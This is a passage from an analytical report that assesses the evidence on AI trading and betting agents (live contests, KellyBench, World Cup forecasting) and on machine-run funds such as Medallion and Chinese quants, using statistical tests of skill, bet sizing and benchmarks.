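| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 50 trading days | 21 | 20.5% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 28 trading days | 6 | 9.6% | 5.9 | About 3.4 |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 2 months | 20 | 40.8% | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| HKU | 6 weeks | 10 | 9.9% | 5.8 | Passes if volatility was below 14% |

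Only the Tesla entry clearly passes, but holding Tesla shares throughout would also have passed, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.0 and a higher return. The entry's result reflects exposure to a rising share price rather than skill.

The thresholds are also calculated as if each winner had been the only entrant. After a Bonferroni correction for six models, Qwen's gain in Alpha Arena would be significant only if its annual volatility was below about 37%. Ether's volatility was 72% in August and September 2025, according to Qian and colleagues' figures. The HKU result is no more convincing, because the best of ten unskilled traders with a volatility of 18% would be expected to do about as well as Qwen.

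Short contests provide equally weak evidence that a model is bad. The worst Sharpe ratio in LiveTradeBench was Kimi K2's −5.3 on Polymarket, which is 2.3 standard errors below zero. That would be statistically significant for a model chosen in advance, but not for the worst of 21.

### Rallies Arena's six-month gains

The best results for AI come from Rallies Arena, which gives models $100,000 each in paper accounts to trade US shares. 吳 (2026), in *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數*, reports these returns for the six months to August 2026:

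| Account | Return |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +77.8% |
| Grok | +60.7% |
| Claude | +24.6% |
| Gemini | +23.8% |
| S&P 500 | about +13% |
| DeepSeek | +5.4% |
| Qwen | −28% |

Four of the six models beat the index, and money split equally among all six would have gained 27%. No other group of models in these tests finished as far ahead of an index.

ChatGPT's gain would be statistically significant on its own if the account's annual volatility was below about 43%, or about 31% after correcting for the testing of six models. The accounts in AI-Trader, which could choose from the whole Nasdaq-100, had volatilities between 22% and 33%. ChatGPT's was probably higher, because it held only a few AI infrastructure companies, which supply chips, cloud computing, data centres and connectors. It had not sold any of them by 24 April, when the account was up 39% and the index 6%, according to Index.vn.

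Earlier standings were very different. AIGazine reported that the contest began in late November 2025 with eight models, and that Grok 4 led at the end of January with a gain of 8.2%. In later standings, also reported by AIGazine, Claude Opus 4.5 led with a gain of 9.4%, while three GPT models had lost between 4% and 9% and trailed the index. According to Index.vn, the winning ChatGPT account started at the beginning of March 2026. The 77.8% figure therefore seems to exclude either other GPT accounts that lost money or the months in which they lost it.

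A simple trading rule that used no AI model gained more than Claude or Gemini did in Rallies Arena over nearly the same months. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, built a program that ranks shares by their returns over the past one and three months and buys the top ten. They designed it to take advice from Claude Haiku 4.5, but their paper-trading account ran on fixed rules throughout. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, the account gained 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

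The program also took much more risk than the index fund. It fell as much as 26.8% below its earlier peak, while the fund never fell more than 6.3%. The program's Sharpe ratio was also lower. ChatGPT and Grok did much better than the program, so its rule can't explain their whole lead. But the S&P 500 is too easy a benchmark for them, and a fairer one would be a portfolio of fast-rising technology shares with the same volatility as theirs.

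### Stock recommendations recorded every day

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) made that kind of comparison in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. They asked several LLMs for stock recommendations every day, using several versions of the request, and recorded the answers before anyone knew the returns. They tracked portfolios that the models kept adjusting as well as portfolios left unchanged after the first purchase.

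The models recommended large companies whose shares had risen recently and were expensive relative to their book value. One version of ChatGPT held about 20 assets and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). The recommended companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly.

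The portfolios earned more than the S&P 500. To find out whether this was skill, Carlin and colleagues used a standard method that matches each share with a group of similar ones. The groups are similar in company size, in price relative to accounting value, and in past return:

abnormal return = share's return − return of the matched group

If Nvidia rises 5% in a month and its group rises 4.5%, Nvidia's abnormal return is 0.5 percentage points. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the abnormal return of a portfolio with a fifth of its money in Nvidia. By this measure, neither the adjusted nor the untouched portfolios had significant abnormal returns.

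This is the best-controlled stock test because it combines advance recording with a suitable benchmark. It could still have missed moderate skill. Grok 4.1 Fast came out in November 2025 and the paper in May 2026, so that model's record covers at most about six months. Over that period, a trader needs a true Sharpe ratio of 4.0 to have an 80% chance of passing.

Concentrated portfolios make skill even harder to detect. Suppose the part of Nvidia's return not shared with similar companies has an annual volatility of 35%. If a fifth of a portfolio is in Nvidia, that holding alone adds 7 points of volatility to the portfolio's abnormal return. Detecting an edge of 5 points a year with that much noise would take about 15 years.

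Carlin and colleagues also wrote their requests to sound like those of an ordinary household investor. They point out that a professional might ask more precise questions. Their result is good evidence against asking a chatbot what to buy, but weaker evidence against using an agent with better data and instructions.

### A large fleet of agents compared with retail traders

Only one of these live tests compares AI agents with people trading in the same market. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two services run by their own company, DX Research Group. They reported bad results, which they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

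On the first service, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and a Qwen model used it to trade 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account lost about half its money, and 16% of accounts made a profit. The test was unusually harsh because every trade cost 2.3%, so 30 trades with the whole account would halve it even if prices never moved.

On the second, more informative service, more than 500 user-created agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives between 8 June and 15 August 2026, mostly in $10,000 paper accounts. Nearly all the active agents ran on a newer Qwen model. By 26 July, the agents had lost $217,000 on closed trades. Without fees they would have lost $148,000, so fees account for only about a third of the loss.

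Barton and colleagues compared the agents with retail accounts of similar size on the same exchange, Hyperliquid:

| | AI agents | Retail accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable trades over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Bets on rising prices | About 78% | About 60% |

The gap between 41% and 50% is only about 1.4 standard errors after adjusting for the market movements that trades on the same day share. It would be 3.4 standard errors if every trade were independent, but Barton and colleagues found that margins of error based on single trades were about 2.5 times too narrow. The comparison also covers only four days, and if prices were falling, that would have hurt the agents' results more than those of the retail accounts. The retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard,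 which may favour successful traders.

The full record of the second service is stronger evidence that the agents lacked an edge. Barton and colleagues split the agents by trading style, instruction template and starting date, and no group was reliably profitable once they accounted for agents trading on the same days. The paper accounts also made profit easier than it would be in real trading, because the agents' orders never moved the price and they never paid the regular charges that real holders of these contracts pay. However, ten weeks is too short to detect a modest edge, because a group would need an observed Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to count as reliably profitable.

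If the retail comparison holds over a longer period, these agents traded worse than ordinary amateurs. None of these tests included the best professionals.

### Do stronger models trade better?

Models with greater general ability mostly did not get better trading results in these tests. Yu and colleagues compared trading returns with scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.38 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. GPT-4.1 earned more on shares than the newer GPT-5. In HKU's test, the trading results did not match the university's own ranking of the models' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost a substantial amount.

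Grok 4.20's win is the best counterexample, because the model was one of the newest in its contest and did well under all four sets of instructions.

These contests had little chance of detecting a real advantage for stronger models, because it can take years of results to tell which of two skilled traders is better. LMArena votes are also a poor measure of the skills a trader needs, since people vote for answers they like.

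For a cleaner comparison, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from their service in June 2026. They gave three recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus, the same information and compared each choice with the best result available. All three fell short of that result by an average of 2.63% to 2.64%, and the difference between them is far too small to matter. The Claude model cost $204 to run and the Qwen model cost $8.

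Without the option of not trading, all three models ranked the available trades about as well as chance. They may therefore have tied because short-term cryptocurrency prices were almost impossible to predict, which would leave a more intelligent model with no advantage. The result might be different for trades based on company accounts or economic news, where understanding a document matters more.

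Models released up to the middle of 2026 had no clear edge in these tests. None of the tests includes a model released that autumn, and these newest models have no comparable record.

### What the model adds to the software around it

A live test measures a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. In Agent Market Arena, changing the framework altered returns more than changing the model did. One framework, HedgeFundAgent, combines the opinions of sixteen specialised agents. It returned −29.15% on Tesla and +39.66% on ether with each of the five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

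Barton and colleagues found similar effects in their own service. Users set an agent's risk level with a slider from 1 to 5, and each step raised its leverage by about 0.4 times its stake. The agents did not adjust leverage to market conditions, and median leverage was 5 times the stake in both the least and most volatile markets.

The screen also affected what agents bought. It listed the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most, and agents bought the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. The two were otherwise similar, so being listed probably caused most of the difference.

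Better software could have reduced the losses without any change to the model. Barton and colleagues recalculated past trades as if an automatic rule had closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position (95% interval 0.21% to 0.57%). But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable, and the agents showed no visible edge in choosing trades.

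Jia and colleagues replayed their trading program with and without advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 to test how much the model contributed. All three versions had simulated returns between 55.5% and 58.7%. In the version with the highest return, the model decided how much cash to hold, and its advice led to 5% on nearly all of the 119 days. A fixed rule of holding 5% cash did about as well. The replay overstated the actual paper-trading account's return by about 26 percentage points, but all three versions share most of that error.

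Most of the contests lack this kind of control. An organiser could run the same software on the same days with a fixed rule or random choices in place of the model, and credit the model only with the difference. The organiser would also need to run several identical copies, because their results can differ by chance alone. Barton and colleagues found a spread of about $3,500 between groups of agents with identical instructions. In another check, starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

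## Prediction, bet sizing and adaptation tested separately

A trader who loses money may have misjudged the market, bet too much on a sound judgement, or kept using a method that had stopped working. The final account balance doesn't show which. Three tests from 2026 recorded enough detail to assess prediction, bet sizing and adaptation separately.

### Trading with tomorrow's newspaper

The investment firm Elm Wealth first ran its Crystal Ball test on people. In the game, 120 adults with finance training saw the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, and could borrow money to do so. The game covered 15 trading days, one for each year from 2008 to 2022. On average the players broke even, and about one in six went bust.

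Five professional macro traders did much better, turning $1 million into an average of $2.3 million. They included the founder of a top-ten macro hedge fund and the head of trading at a large US bank.

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports how models from four families played the game ten times each. The front page gives players the news, so they only have to judge how markets will react and decide how much to bet. Claude got the direction right 60.7% of the time and ChatGPT 54.3%, which the firm considers about as good as the professionals. Grok (48.8%) and Gemini (42.3%) did worse than a coin toss. All four bet far too much, with average stock positions of 7 to 12 times their wealth.

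Elm Wealth judged the bets by a rule named after the economist Robert Merton. Suppose a bet has an average return of m above the risk-free rate and a volatility of s, and an investor puts f times their wealth into it. The average gain is f × m, and the variance is f² × s². An investor with risk aversion A treats variance as a cost, so the bet is worth

f × m − A × f² × s² / 2

This is highest when f = m / (A × s²). The volatility of the investor's wealth is then f × s, which simplifies to

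best volatility = Sharpe ratio / A

Kelly's rule, the case where A is 1, gives the fastest long-run growth, but most people would find the swings too large. Elm Wealth told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American, and puts such a person's risk aversion, A, between 2 and 4. Claude's Sharpe ratio was 0.31 per day, so the daily volatility of its wealth should have been 7.8% to 15.5%, but it was 33.3%.

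The table applies the rule to every version the firm tested. All Sharpe ratios and volatilities are daily.

| Model | Sharpe ratio | Best volatility | Actual volatility | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, basic | 0.31 | 7.8% to 15.5% | 33.3% | $2.59 million |
| ChatGPT, basic | 0.21 | 5.3% to 10.5% | 19.4% | $1.47 million |
| Grok, basic | 0.12 | 3.0% to 6.0% | 34.8% | $0.97 million |
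| Gemini, basic | 0.02 | 0.5% to 1.0% | 38.5% | $0.49 million |
| Claude, high reasoning | 0.50 | 12.5% to 25.0% | 19.5% | $3.34 million |
| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 0.34 | 8.5% to 17.0% | 27.0% | $2.76 million |
| Gemini, high reasoning | 0.16 | 4.0% to 8.0% | 53.3% | $0.53 million |
| Claude, after the book | 0.47 | 11.8% to 23.5% | 4.8% | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT, after the book | 0.32 | 8.0% to 16.0% | 4.1% | $1.20 million |
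| Gemini, after the book | 0.22 | 5.5% to 11.0% | 9.9% | $1.30 million |
| Grok, after the book | 0.14 | 3.5% to 7.0% | 6.3% | $1.12 million |

The high-reasoning version of Gemini shows how a player with some skill can lose money by betting too much. Its daily returns averaged 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 0.083 − 0.533²/2 = −0.059 per day. At that rate, a typical player loses about 60% of their money in 15 days, compared with Gemini's actual loss of 47%.

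The book was Elm Wealth's guide to position sizing, which the firm told the models to read before playing. The models then took much less risk, and Claude and ChatGPT became too cautious, but their Sharpe ratios hardly changed. This is good evidence that prediction and bet sizing are separate skills, because the book changed how the models sized their bets but had little effect on how well they predicted.

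When Elm Wealth asked the four models to bet on a biased coin, all of them gave excellent answers based on Kelly's rule, but they didn't apply the rule to stocks and bonds.

Claude rose from 0.31 to 0.50, but not purely because of more reasoning, since the firm also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the larger Claude Opus 4.7. ChatGPT rose from 0.21 to 0.34 with a higher reasoning setting, and this comparison is cleaner because both versions ran on GPT-5.

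### Memory and the small number of days

The models may have remembered some of the 15 days, since all are in the past and a front page is easy to date. Elm Wealth told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok, but a model can use a memory without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The firm's record of each day's bets suggests that Claude's memory was incomplete at best. On 13 of the 15 days, the basic version bet on the stock market in the same direction in all ten games. On four of those days it was wrong every time, including one when the S&P 500 rose 2.7%. The professionals may have remembered some days too, because they had probably been trading through much of the period.

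Claude's consistency also means that ten games provide little more evidence than one. Over 15 days, a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.31 is 1.2 standard errors above zero and a ratio of 0.50 is 1.9, but statistical significance in a sample this small requires about 2.1. The difference between the two Claude models would be significant only if their daily returns had a correlation of about 0.95 or more. With five professionals and 15 days, the test could have detected only a very large gap between people and AI.

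The evidence on bet sizing is much stronger. A model's volatility depends mostly on how much it bets, so 15 days is enough to measure it.

### A season of football betting

The Crystal Ball test gives every player an edge, whereas KellyBench, published in April 2026, requires an AI agent to find one. Grady and colleagues had five models bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000. Each agent received decades of match results, player statistics and past odds, and wrote its own prediction program. After each of about 120 match days, it received the new results and could revise the program.

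The bookmaker's margin was about 5.3%, so someone exactly as accurate as the odds would lose about 5% of what they bet. Agents had to bet on every match day, but could bet as little as a penny.

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measures the accuracy of the agents' forecasts. The table shows how much worse each agent's log loss was than the market's on the bets that agent placed. The last column gives the score on a 52-point rubric that Grady and colleagues wrote with advice from people who had worked at quantitative betting funds.

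| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above market | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 | 12.7% |

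Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. GPT-5.4 and Claude had a log loss 0.016 above the market's, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.6% lower than the odds did. Kimi's probability was about 8% lower. By Kelly's growth formula, a bettor who is less accurate than the price loses money in the long run even before paying the bookmaker's margin.

Early press reports used an older version of the results, with three runs per model. AI Directory reported that Claude had done best, losing 11%, while GPT-5.4 had lost 13.6%. After five runs, GPT-5.4 was ahead of Claude, though the difference is still not statistically significant.

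Bad bet sizing made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, but in 9 of the 25 runs the agent used no principled method to size its bets. In 7 runs the agent wrote code for the rule but never used it. Kimi wrote a correct function, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

The agents also adapted poorly. In 22 runs the agent had no general method for newly promoted teams, whose past results are a bad guide. On the opening day, one of Claude's programs gave Burnley a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, when the odds implied 12.5%. Claude followed the program and lost 13% of its bankroll.

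Runs that kept adapting lost 11% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70%. Stronger models adapted more often, which may explain much of that gap. Gemini's only run that retrained its program gained 33.7%, while its other four lost an average of 91%. But Claude's most profitable run never adapted during the season, so one good result is weak evidence about the value of retraining.

### Could the agents have done better?

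Grady and colleagues tested whether Claude lacked knowledge or tools. They gave it a research report and more than 30 papers on sports prediction, and in a further test also ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Neither change raised its average return over three runs. Claude read the report but not all of the papers, and its strategy score with this material was 29.5%, the same as in the three comparison runs.

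Giving Claude the experts' rubric helped much more. Its strategy score rose to 55.0%, and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Claude could evidently carry out a better strategy than it had come up with by itself.

A person with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the same task and gained 5.1%, with a strategy score of 73.1%. They designed about 260 inputs for their model and kept fewer than ten after strict testing. This is weak evidence of a human edge, because the strategy made only 39 bets and had a 38% chance of losing money by its own estimates. A deep-learning researcher new to sports betting lost 4.3%, and a standard statistical model from the 1990s lost 15.4%. Grady and colleagues write at one point that the statistical model beat every AI, but in their own figures it ranks behind GPT-5.4 and Claude.

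The paper acknowledges that a single season limits what the results can show, and that Premier League odds are among the most accurate anywhere. The final odds may also reflect late news about injuries and line-ups, which the agents did not receive. The paper does not test teams of agents, partly because one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

The season was also in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Manchester City had won the opening match 3–0, then decided to rely on its program instead. If other agents used such memories without saying so, they used them badly, and their forecasting skill was even lower than the results suggest.

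### Four models and a bookmaker at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four models forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches about a day before it was played, so they could not have memorized the results. Each model could search the web and stake up to $100 of play money per match.

Each Brier score below is the sum of the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. The last column is the correlation between the size of a model's bets and its confidence in them.

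| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on money staked | Bets against the favourite | Stake and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.469 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | −18.1% | 58% | −0.20 |
| Grok | 0.471 | +10.3% | 5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | +8.0% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | +3.7% | 14% | 0.54 |

Claude and Grok forecast equally well, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, but it often bet on outsiders that it gave a better chance of winning than the odds implied, and it staked more on them. Grok nearly always backed the favourite. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10.0%, so Grok's profit required no skill beyond reading the odds.

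The returns are weaker evidence than they look. If each model had staked the same amount on every bet, Claude's loss and Grok's profit would both be less than 1.4 standard errors from zero. Claude's approach also did worse because favourites won more often than their odds implied, which might not happen in the next tournament. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for all four models, but their table shows that Grok made 33% on five such bets.

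Other World Cup studies also found models close to the market in accuracy. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found that six models averaged 63.9% correct results, compared with 64.4% for always choosing the bookmaker's favourite. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, tested 13 systems, and the best got 70.7% right. Human fans scored 69.7% and the bookmaker BetVictor 68.3%, though not always on the same matches or with equally recent information.

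Models that see the odds may copy them. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro as several specialised agents, told them not to use odds, and had them predict the exact scores of the last 56 matches. The agent that read team news scored 1.07 on the main measure, where higher is better, and the betting market scored 1.03. The difference could easily be luck. The result is still a sign that a model can match the market without being given the odds, although news articles often reflect them. Adding a critic and an agent that combined the forecasts did not improve on the news agent.

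### How a small forecasting error becomes a large loss

A forecaster can be almost as accurate as the market and still choose bad bets. Suppose the market's odds are exactly right, and a model's estimates are 5 percentage points too high half the time and 5 points too low the rest. The estimates are right on average, but the model bets only when its estimate is above the market's, so every bet it makes is based on an overestimate.

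*JockeyBench* (2026), a horse-racing test from October, shows this in nine models, including two versions of GPT-6. When the models forecast directly, seven of the nine underestimated how often their top picks would win, but all nine were overconfident on the bets that Kelly's rule selected. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its selected horses an average winning chance of 16.8%, but only 5.2% won.

GLM lost 56% of the money it staked and would have lost 55% with equal stakes, so bet sizing was not the main problem.

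Bet sizing matters more when a bettor reinvests their whole bankroll. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) compared strategies for prediction markets and found that Kelly's rule wiped out many models' bankrolls. The rule sized bets as if every disagreement with the market were a real edge, so the models' largest mistakes led to their largest bets.

One remedy is to blend the model's forecast with the market's, as Benter did in horse racing. The Claude run that lost 13% of its bankroll on the opening day of KellyBench then switched to such a blend. Its bankroll fell as low as 61% of its starting amount but ended the season close to that amount. Blending shrinks the bettor's estimated edge, whether or not the edge is real, so the bettor makes fewer and smaller bets.

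### Which skill limits performance

Whether prediction or bet sizing is the main limit depends on whether the trader has an edge. In the Crystal Ball test, seeing the next day's news provided an edge, and bet sizing was the main weakness. In KellyBench and at the World Cup, no model was reliably more accurate than the odds, so prediction was the main limit. The right bet without an edge is zero, so perfect sizing could have saved the KellyBench agents from ruin but could not have made them a reliable profit. Most real trading is closer to KellyBench, because traders don't get the news a day early.

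Bet sizing looks like the easiest of the three skills to fix. The formula is known, a developer can generate unlimited practice bets with known odds, and reading one book removed most of the excess risk. A separate program can also enforce limits, whatever the model proposes. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) recommends such outside checks because models betting play money slightly overspent their budget in three runs.

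Training could plausibly improve adaptation too. KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training and rewards an agent for the growth of its bankroll after each match day. But with only three seasons, a model could memorize the results instead of learning to adapt. The gain from the experts' rubric suggests that better instructions would achieve part of this improvement without training.

Prediction is the hardest to fix, because the model has to become more accurate than a price that is also becoming more accurate. Training on past results can improve forecasts, but each season or market year adds only a limited number of new outcomes, all affected by luck. The person who beat the odds in KellyBench did it mainly by rejecting most of their own ideas. A model could learn to do the same, and it would then bet less often.

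These tests provide little evidence of how fast each skill is improving. The published results for the Crystal Ball test, KellyBench and the four-model World Cup study cover only models older than GPT-6. *JockeyBench* includes GPT-6 models, but they were still overconfident about the bets they chose.

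## What machine-run funds and trading firms show

Public tests mostly cover general models that trade small sums with simple software. For decades, some firms have let specialised models choose their trades, using private data and billions of dollars. The best of these firms has earned higher returns than every well-known human investor, but only with a limited amount of money.

### Renaissance's Medallion fund

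Renaissance's Medallion fund, started in 1988, averaged 66% a year before fees up to 2018 and had no losing year. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports these figures from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. After fees, Medallion averaged about 39% and lost money only in 1989. 虎嗅网's *幻方一个月跌22%，中国量化从“印钞机”到集体回撤，问题出在哪* (2026), a Chinese commentary, compares this with about 20% a year for Warren Buffett and 10% for the S&P 500.

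The commentary also puts Medallion's long-run Sharpe ratio above 2. Over 31 years, a ratio of 2 is 2 × √31 ≈ 11 standard errors above zero. If the figures are accurate, luck can't explain them, even if Medallion was picked as the best of many thousands of funds.

But Medallion manages only about $10 billion. Renaissance's founder, James Simons, removed the last outside investors in 2005 because returns began to fall when the fund grew above a certain size, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers 11 Billion Exodus Meager Quant Returns*. The fund can't keep reinvesting all its profits, because $10 billion growing at 66% a year would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years.

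Renaissance's funds for outside investors have done far worse than Medallion. By mid-April 2020, Medallion had gained 24% for the year, while the three outside funds had each lost 7% to 9%. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020) attributes the gap to different strategies. Medallion makes short-term trades in many kinds of asset, with a lot of borrowed money. The largest outside fund, Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), buys only shares and holds them for long periods. Medallion finished 2020 with a gain of 76%, while the outside funds had their worst year ever.

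RIEF gained 22.7% in 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Suffers Huge Losses October*. But it gained only 2.3% in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Taub (2025), *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. By the end of October 2026, it was up 12.3% for the year. Its assets fell from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion in 2025.

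Renaissance runs all these funds, but its models, data and researchers were not enough to reproduce Medallion's returns with longer holding periods and more money. The firm may also keep its best ideas for the fund its employees own. Either way, Medallion shows that machine-driven dominance is possible in a niche, but not that it spreads to the rest of trading. After more than 30 years, other traders still earn most of the market's profit.

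Medallion is also weak evidence that AI can trade without expert staff. Renaissance has about 300 employees, 90 of them with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields, and Simons credited the team rather than AI.

### Chinese quantitative funds in 2025

Quantitative funds use statistical models to choose their trades. Those in China that only buy shares returned 44.7% on average in 2025, according to figures from the brokerage Citic Securities cited in Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers*. 中财网's *AI量化基金吸金狂潮 规模一年翻逾倍* (2026) puts their lead over human managers at 20.3 percentage points, which implies a human average of about 24.4%.

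Both articles report that Chinese quants' assets more than doubled in about a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan (roughly $384 billion). Other totals differ because they count different funds. GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026) gives a May estimate of 2.25 trillion yuan, including about 0.5 trillion in funds open to the general public. Quant strategies that only buy shares also grew quickly, from 0.72 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 to 1.83 trillion in June 2026, as *上半年百亿私募扩容至142家，平均收益13.36%，27只量化私募指增产品收益突破50%* (杨, 2026) reports.

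A 20-point lead over the average manager is well above parity with typical professionals, at least for one year, but it isn't dominance. The comparison also uses total returns, so it doesn't separate skill from exposure to small companies or other investment styles.

Index-enhanced products, a common type of Chinese quant product, make part of this separation easier. Each holds shares similar to those in an index and tries to beat that index. Its excess return is its return minus the index's. The averages below come from 梁 (2026), *142家百亿私募，一半是量化！规模扩容，为何赚超额更难了？*, except the index returns, which are the difference between the other two rows.

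| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product return | 17.3% | 16.3% |
| Index return | About 3% | About 13% |
| Excess return, in points | 14.2 | 3.1 |

A client who looked only at returns would have noticed little change, although the excess return had fallen by almost four fifths.

Li Chunyu, a fund manager quoted in the article, gives several reasons. Between 40% and 50% of trading was in the hottest 5% of technology shares, which hurt funds that spread their money widely. Small companies lagged, shares that had fallen did not rebound as the models had predicted, and too many firms used similar signals. The damage from small companies suggests that some of the earlier excess return came from exposure to them. 财新网's *AI产业链赛道拥挤 私募业绩分化* (2026) also reports large losses at quant products that favour the very smallest companies. Nobody has published a full factor calculation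 for these funds, so it is unknown how much of the 20-point lead came from company size.

The 2026 averages are also subject to survivorship bias, because they cover the 1,236 products that displayed their results and omit those that closed or stopped reporting. If a fifth of all products had disappeared after trailing their index by 10 points, the true average excess return for the first half of 2026 would be 0.8 × 3.1 − 0.2 × 10 ≈ 0.5 points instead of 3.1. The same correction would reduce the 2025 figure from 14.2 points to 9.4. Human-run funds disappear too, so survivorship probably distorts the gap between people and machines less than it distorts either group's returns.

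Of 227 products with displayed results since 2022, only nine beat their index by at least 10 points in every year up to August 2026 (陈, 2026, *量化指增连续多年超额逾10%有多难*). If every product had a 50% chance of reaching that margin in each of the five periods, about seven would have done so every time by luck. The real chance was probably lower in difficult years such as 2024, so some of the nine may well have lasting skill. Seven of the nine came from firms that manage more than 10 billion yuan.

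The quants' profits may also depend on weak opponents. 虎嗅网 argues that quants profited mainly from the mistakes of Chinese retail investors, who own 30% to 39% of the market by value but do 60% to 70% of the trading. Retail investors do only 20% to 25% of the trading in the United States, so similar models would earn less there if that argument is right.

### People and machines in 2026

The Chinese quants' lead did not last. In July 2026, at least eight of the nine products that High-Flyer, one of the largest quants, displayed lost more than 20%. Large quants rebounded in August, according to *8月平均收益超10%！百亿量化私募快速“回血* (梁, 2026), but did badly again in October when technology shares fell.

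| Period | Chinese quants | Human managers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +44.7% | +24.4% |
| August 2026 | +10.0% | +0.7% |
| October 2026 | Below −10% | −11% |
| January to October 2026 | −6% or worse | +16% |

The October and ten-month figures for quants cover six types of strategy that only buy shares, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). The human figures for those periods are Goldman Sachs estimates for China-focused stock pickers, from *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026). By these figures, the stock pickers were at least 22 points ahead for the year, which would more than reverse the 2025 gap. But the two groups are not well matched, because Goldman's stock pickers are probably international hedge funds, which can also buy Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong and New York, while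 the quants' products follow mainland indexes.

The quants trailed their indexes in October but still beat them over the ten months, by as much as 18.5 points for products linked to the smallest companies. Market-neutral quants, which sell some shares short to cancel out the market's movements, lost 3% to 5% that month. A falling market can't fully explain those losses, so the share selection must also have been poor or the hedges must have missed some exposures.

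Stock pickers also had some of the best results elsewhere in Asia. 金融界's *波动市奖励主动进攻者! 小型对冲基金靠精选个股、事件催化与亚洲敞口斩获最强阿尔法* (2026) reports first-half gains of 95.1% for the TAL China Focus fund and 62.7% for Keystone, against 18.6% for a fund run by the quant firm Qube. These gains are total returns, though the article calls them alpha, and they came from funds that bet on companies supplying the AI boom. Shares in one such company, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, had risen about 850% in twelve months. The funds also attracted attention because their returns were high, so they are weak evidence that human stock pickers outperform machines.

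Outside China, many quant funds lost about 1% in October, less than most human stock pickers and macro traders lost, and Renaissance Technologies' RIEF fund gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Neither human-run nor machine-run funds led consistently in 2026.

### What language models add at trading firms

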